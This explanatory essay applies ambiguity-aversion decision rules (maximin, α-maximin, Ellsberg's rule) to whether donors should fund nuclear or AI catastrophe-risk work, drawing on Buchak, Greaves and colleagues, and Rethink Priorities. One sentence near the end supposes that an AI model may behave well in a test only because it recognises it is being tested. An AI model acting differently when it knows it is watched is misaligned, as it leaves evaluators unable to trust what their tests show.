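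Most of the people Ellsberg asked preferred the known urn, whichever color they were betting on. No single probability can explain both choices. Someone who prefers the known urn when betting on black must think the chance of drawing black from the unknown urn is below 50%. If they also prefer the known urn when betting on red, they must think the chance of drawing red from the unknown urn is below 50% too, but the two chances must add up to 100%.

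Ellsberg's other example uses one urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions.

| Choice | Bet | Winning balls |
|---|---|---|
| First | Red | 30 |
| First | Black | 0 to 60 |
| Second | Red or yellow | 30 to 90 |
| Second | Black or yellow | 60 |

Most people choose red in the first pair and black or yellow in the second. The only difference between the pairs is that yellow loses on both bets in the first and wins on both in the second. According to the statistician Leonard Savage's "sure-thing principle," a result that is the same for both options shouldn't affect which one you choose, so anyone who prefers red in the first pair should prefer red or yellow in the second. Ellsberg found that some leading theorists, including Savage, broke the principle and kept to their choices after thinking about it.

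### The worst-case rule and α-maximin

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, proposed a rule that fits these choices. A person who can't settle on one probability uses a set of them, C, and judges each option by the lowest expected value that any probability in the set gives it:

value of an option = min, over all P in C, of its expected value under P.

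If the unknown urn could have any mix of red and black balls, the worst case for a bet on either color is that every ball is the other color. The bet then has no chance of winning, so the known urn is better for both colors. The person doesn't need one consistent belief about the urn, because each bet has its own worst case.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences meet a short list of conditions chooses as if by this rule. Most of the conditions are standard, such as ranking every pair of options consistently. A less familiar one allows for hedging by requiring that if two options are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. For example, if you tossed a fair coin to decide which color to bet on in the unknown urn, your chance of winning would be exactly 50% whatever the urn contained. The proof doesn't determine which probabilities belong in the set.

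Few people are as cautious as the worst-case rule. A more flexible rule, α-maximin, also considers the best case:

value of an option = α × (highest expected value) + (1 − α) × (lowest expected value).

An α of 0 gives the worst-case rule. Anyone with an α below 0.5 is averse to ambiguity, and anyone with an α above 0.5 seeks it. It can be hard to distinguish caution from ignorance in people's choices. For example, a person with an α of 0.4 who thinks the unknown urn could contain any mix of balls will value every bet on it the same as a person who follows the worst-case rule and thinks it has between 40 and 60 black balls.

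Ellsberg's own rule combined the worst case with the person's best estimate, and gave the estimate more weight the more the person trusted it.

### Buchak on charitable giving

The philosopher Lara Buchak has worked out what α-maximin implies for donors. Suppose one program is sure to do 1 unit of good, and another lowers the chance of a disaster that would do 100 units of harm. If the second program lowers that chance by exactly one percentage point, it also does 1 unit of good on average. If it might lower the chance by anything from zero to two points, it does between 0 and 2 units on average, and α-maximin values it at 2α. That is less than 1 for anyone averse to ambiguity, so the ambiguity counts against the second program.

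Buchak distinguishes ambiguity aversion from caution about known risks. People who give extra weight to the worst outcomes even when they know the odds have more reason to fund disaster prevention. A donor with both attitudes could therefore favor either disaster prevention or, say, malaria nets. Caution about known risks gives a donor little reason to choose between nuclear work and AI work, since both aim to prevent disasters.

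Buchak finds that splitting money between two programs helps with ambiguity only when the programs' probabilities constrain each other. Suppose you have $200 to give to two charities, and each $100 does either 1 or 2 units of good. The chance that a given charity does 2 units is somewhere between 25% and 75%, so giving everything to one charity has an expected value between 2.5 and 3.5 units. If you know that the two chances add up to 100%, perhaps because the charities rely on opposing theories, splitting the money has an expected value of exactly 3 units, which anyone averse to ambiguity prefers. If both chances could be 25% at once, or both 75%, the expected value of splitting ranges from 2.5 to 3.5 units, the same as for giving everything to one charity.

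For nuclear and AI work, the second case seems closer to the truth. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, people with high estimates of one risk tended to have high estimates of the other. Low estimates of both risks are therefore compatible, and a donor who splits money between the two causes gets little protection against both programs doing less than hoped. Splitting might offer more protection if the money went to two AI programs based on opposite views of how developers will build advanced systems.

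### Nuclear at 2%, AI anywhere from 0.1% to 20%

An example shows why the donor's aim matters. Suppose the chance of a nuclear catastrophe is known to be 2%, and the chance of an AI catastrophe could be anything from 0.1% to 20%. Either catastrophe would do 100 units of harm, so each percentage point of risk adds 1 unit of expected harm. A donor can fund a nuclear program or an AI program, and each would cut the risk it targets by a tenth.

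| | AI risk is 0.1% | AI risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm with neither program | 2.10 | 22.0 |
| Expected harm with the nuclear program | 1.90 | 21.8 |
| Expected harm with the AI program | 2.09 | 20.0 |
| Harm the nuclear program prevents | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| Harm the AI program prevents | 0.01 | 2.0 |

A donor averse to ambiguity about how the world turns out compares the expected harm that remains under each program. In the worst case, an AI risk of 20%, the AI program leaves 20 units of harm and the nuclear program leaves 21.8, so this donor picks AI. Under α-maximin, the donor still picks AI unless α is above about 0.9, which would mean strongly seeking ambiguity. The AI program also reduces ambiguity about the future, narrowing the range of expected harm from 19.9 units to 17.9, while the nuclear program does not change the range's width.

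A donor averse to ambiguity about the difference they make compares the harm each program prevents. The nuclear program prevents 0.2 units for certain, while the AI program may prevent only 0.01, so a worst-case planner picks the nuclear program. Under α-maximin, the AI program is worth 0.01 + 1.99α, which is less than 0.2 only if α is below about 0.1. Someone that cautious would rather bet on black from an urn known to have 10 black balls in 100 than bet on either color from an urn that could hold any mix of the two. A donor with milder ambiguity aversion picks the AI program.

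The cutoff is so low because the midpoint of the AI range is about 10%, five times the nuclear risk. If the AI risk were between 0.1% and 3.9%, with a midpoint of 2%, the programs would differ only in ambiguity. Any aversion to ambiguity about the difference one makes would then favor nuclear work, while any aversion to ambiguity about the world would favor AI work.

Ellsberg's rule also makes nuclear work easier to justify for a donor who cares about the difference they personally make. If this donor's best estimate of the AI risk is 2%, the two programs look equally good at that estimate, and any doubt about it makes the donor choose nuclear. If the best estimate is 5%, the donor chooses nuclear only when that estimate gets less than about 39% of the weight. People who agree about the evidence and are all averse to ambiguity can therefore disagree about which program to fund because they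 use different rules.

### What changes the answer

The example assumes that each program removes a tenth of its risk. If each instead removed a fixed and known amount, say 0.05 percentage points, it would prevent 0.05 units of harm whether the AI risk was 0.1% or 20%. The ambiguity about AI would no longer affect the comparison, and both kinds of donor would be indifferent. Real programs probably fall between these cases. A program that blocks one well-understood route to disaster removes a roughly fixed amount of risk, while a method that makes all AI systems a little safer removes a share of whatever risk there is.

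The 2% figure for nuclear risk is also uncertain, and either program could backfire. The table shows how the choice changes with each assumption. In the rows with a nuclear range, the two risks can both be at the low end or both at the high end. In the last two rows, a program either cuts the risk it targets by a tenth or raises it by a twentieth, and nobody knows how likely each outcome is.

| Assumption | Donor averse to ambiguity about the world | Donor averse to ambiguity about their own difference |
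|---|---|---|
| Original example | AI if α is below 0.90 | Nuclear if α is below 0.10 |
| Each program removes the same known amount | No preference | No preference |
| Nuclear risk is 0.5–8% | AI if α is below 0.97 | Nuclear if α is below 0.03 |
| Nuclear risk is 0.05–8% | AI for every α | AI for every α |
| AI program might backfire | Nuclear for every α | Nuclear if α is below 0.40 |
| Either program might backfire | Neither if α is below 0.33, otherwise nuclear | Neither if α is below 0.33, otherwise AI |

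When nuclear risk is given as a range, a worst-case planner who cares about the difference they personally make chooses nuclear work only if the *lowest* plausible nuclear risk is higher than the lowest plausible AI risk. That may not be true for the most severe outcomes. Over about 50 years, Grilo's and Ord's nuclear estimates run from roughly 3 in 10 billion to 1 in 2,000. Thorstad's and Kokotajlo's AI estimates run from 2 in 10 million to 65%, though for a somewhat different set of outcomes. The AI range is higher at both ends, so if both programs removed the same share of their risk, every version of the rule would favor AI work. A donor could reasonably leave out the most extreme estimates, but the rules provide no way to decide where the range should end, and their recommendations depend heavily on that choice.

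The possibility that AI work backfires and raises the risk has the opposite effect. For a donor who cares about the world, the worst case is then that the AI risk is 20% and the program pushes it to 21%. Total expected harm in that case is 23 units, against 21.8 with the nuclear program. Nuclear work also has the better best case, at 1.9 units against 2.09, so α-maximin favors it at any value of α. This result depends on the fact that α-maximin uses only the best and worst totals. It leaves out the case in which the AI risk is high and the program works, where AI work does the most good.

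A *known* chance of backfire weakens the case for the AI program much less than an unknown one. If the program had a one in three chance of raising the risk by 5% and otherwise cut it by 10%, it would cut the risk by 5% on average. A worst-case planner who cared about the world would still pick AI as long as the chance of backfire was below 60%.

Ambiguity about the size of the AI risk therefore gives a donor who cares about the world a reason to work on it, since the risk may be high, but ambiguity about whether the work succeeds gives both kinds of donor a reason to avoid it, since the work may be useless or harmful, as in Buchak's analysis. In the original example, AI work remains the better choice for a worst-case planner who cares about the world as long as the work is sure to remove at least 1% of the AI risk. Estimates of what the work achieves are so poor that some donors will not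 be sure of even that much.

### Whose difference matters

Donors naturally ask what difference they make, and effective altruists often describe their aim in those terms. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) argues that wanting to make a difference is harmless only when it leads to the same choices as wanting the world to be better, and that under uncertainty the two desires can lead to different choices.

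In one of their cases, Jon can join the rescue effort after a landslide. If the landslide is severe, his help saves six people and 14 still die. If it is mild, his help saves two people and one dies. Someone who cared most about the difference they made would hope for the severe landslide. A donor to the AI program in the example would likewise have to hope the AI risk was 20%, because the program would then prevent 200 times as much harm. Greaves and colleagues concede that this preference may be harmless, since Jon can't choose how bad the landslide is and should help in either case.

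Their objection to ambiguity aversion concerns what happens when several people act on it. Suppose two people each bet on one of Ellsberg's urns to save lives. The first wins if a black ball comes out of the urn she chooses, and the second wins if a red ball comes out of hers. A win saves 10 lives with the known urn and the equivalent of, say, 10.5 with the unknown one. Both think the chance of black in the unknown urn is between 40% and 60%. If α is below about 0.38, each prefers the known urn, because she wants to be more certain of the difference she herself makes. But if both choose the same urn, exactly one of them must win. They therefore save 10 lives for certain with the known urn, and would have saved 10.5 for certain if both had chosen the unknown one.

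Donors to AI safety could make the same mistake. Two research programs might rely on opposite assumptions, so that exactly one will turn out to be useful. If two donors each fund a different one, together they are certain to support a useful program. But if each considers only their own grant, both may choose a safer option that does less good.

If the two people in the urn case cared about the total number of lives saved, they could avoid the mistake. Once one of them had chosen the unknown urn, the other would remove all the ambiguity by choosing it too. Greaves and colleagues conclude that aversion to ambiguity about the difference one makes oneself isn't purely benevolent, though they don't consider the argument conclusive.

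They have a stronger case against *risk* aversion about the difference one makes, where the probabilities are known. Suppose a fair coin flip determines how well things go.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 30 |

Option B gives even chances of 10 and 30, which is better than option A's even chances of 10 and 20. But option A makes a difference of 10 either way, while option B makes a difference of either 0 or 30. A donor who is risk-averse enough about the difference they make will pick A, even though its prospects are worse for the world. A donor can be ambiguity-averse without making this mistake, so ambiguity aversion is somewhat easier to defend.

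The best defense of caring about the difference one personally makes is that people want their lives to mean something. Someone who spends a career on a risk that was never real, or on work that could never have reduced a real one, may feel that the sacrifice was for nothing. Greaves and colleagues accept that this explains many people's choices, but reply that if the meaning is supposed to come from helping others, it is odd to find more meaning in a choice that helps others less.

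This reply is persuasive for a donor whose only aim is to do good. It is less persuasive for someone choosing a career, who may also want to look back on their life with satisfaction. That is a legitimate reason to prefer nuclear work, but it doesn't show that nuclear work does more good. Buchak leaves open whether donors should think of giving as an individual or a collective project, and whether they should follow their own attitude to ambiguity or that of the people they are trying to help.

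### Rethink Priorities' models

In Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, Laura Duffy quantifies several of these attitudes. Her models compare work on existential risks in general with projects in global health and animal welfare, but don't compare nuclear work with AI work. A "risky" project does more good on average than a "conservative" one, but is less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire.

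The scores below are powers of ten. A score of 3 means at least 1,000 units of value per $1,000 spent, and a negative score means the project is worse than doing nothing. The long-lasting projects affect the next 10,000 to 100,000 years, and the short-lived one affects the next 100 to 1,000. Scores are best compared within a column, because the units can differ between models.

| Project | No aversion | Mild ambiguity aversion | Strong ambiguity aversion | Averse to making no difference | Extra weight on the worst states | The same, with strong ambiguity aversion |
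|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, long-lasting | 5 | 3 | −5 | −5 | 4 | −4 |
| Conservative, long-lasting | 4 | 4 | 4 | −3 | 3 | 3 |
| Conservative, short-lived | 2 | 2 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Malaria nets | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two columns after "No aversion" concern ambiguity about how much a project lowers the risk. Strong aversion moves the risky project from best in the table to worst, but both conservative projects stay well ahead of malaria nets. How dependable a project is matters more than whether it addresses an existential risk.

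The model also recommends against the risky project when it combines strong ambiguity aversion with a concern for the worst states of the world. So donors who are concerned for the world may still reject an ambiguous project, much as both kinds of donor rejected AI work in the earlier example because it could backfire.

Projects score lowest in the column for people averse to making no difference. A project gets credit there only if it prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, and nearly every project will fail to do that. Rethink Priorities illustrates the attitude with a choice between saving 10 people for certain and a gamble that might save 1,000. Someone who maximizes expected value takes the gamble if its chance of success is above 1%. Someone who requires a chance of at least 3% would reject all the existential risk projects in the models. This attitude counts against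 both nuclear and AI work, because a single donor is very unlikely to prevent either catastrophe.

Many of the inputs are guesses, as Duffy acknowledges, so the individual scores aren't robust. But the models still give a donor who dislikes ambiguity another reason to choose carefully among projects within each field.

### Refusing information and reversing plans

Some economists think nobody should follow these rules. Al-Najjar and Weinstein, in *The ambiguity aversion literature*, argue that treating Ellsberg's choices as rational leads to behavior most economists would call absurd, such as avoiding information or letting sunk costs affect a decision.

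The three-color urn shows how this can happen. Suppose you follow the worst-case rule and have bet on black or yellow, which wins on 60 of the 90 balls. Someone draws a ball and offers to tell you, for free, whether it is yellow. If it isn't, you may switch your bet from black to red.

If you learn that the ball isn't yellow, it is either one of the 30 red balls or one of the black balls, which could number anywhere from 0 to 60. The chance that it is red is at least one in three, while the chance that it is black could be zero. Under the worst-case rule, you would therefore switch to red, even though you had planned to stay with black.

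If you can foresee the switch, you know that accepting the information amounts to betting on red or yellow, which might win on only 30 of the 90 balls. Accepting it would cut your guaranteed chance of winning from two in three to one in three, so under the rule you should refuse it. You could accept the information and stay with black because that was your plan, but then you would be letting an earlier decision override what the rule now recommends, which looks a lot like honoring a sunk cost. A person who maximizes expected value with a single probability never has this problem, because free information can't make their prospects worse.

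Siniscalchi replies in *Two out of three ain't bad* that such behavior results from basic trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. In the urn case, you can see the information's value and still refuse it, because you expect to use it in a way you now think is a mistake. People sensibly avoid similar temptations elsewhere, for example by putting savings where they can't easily spend them.

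The problem also doesn't arise when a study would reveal the true probability, because an ambiguity-averse donor would have no reason to refuse it. In the example with a known nuclear risk, a worst-case planner who cares about the difference they make can be sure of preventing 0.2 units of harm by funding nuclear work. After learning the exact AI risk, the planner could keep funding nuclear work if that risk was below 2% and switch to AI work if it was higher. They would prevent at least 0.2 units in every case, and often more.

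The difficulty arises with partial evidence whose meaning depends on things the donor still doesn't know. In the urn, the probability that a ball is red, given that it isn't yellow, depends on the unknown number of black balls. Much of the evidence about AI is like this. For example, a model may behave well in a test only because it recognized that it was being tested.

Donors could avoid reversing their plans by committing to them in advance, for instance by signing a ten-year grant. But this would limit their ability to respond to useful evidence as well as confusing evidence.
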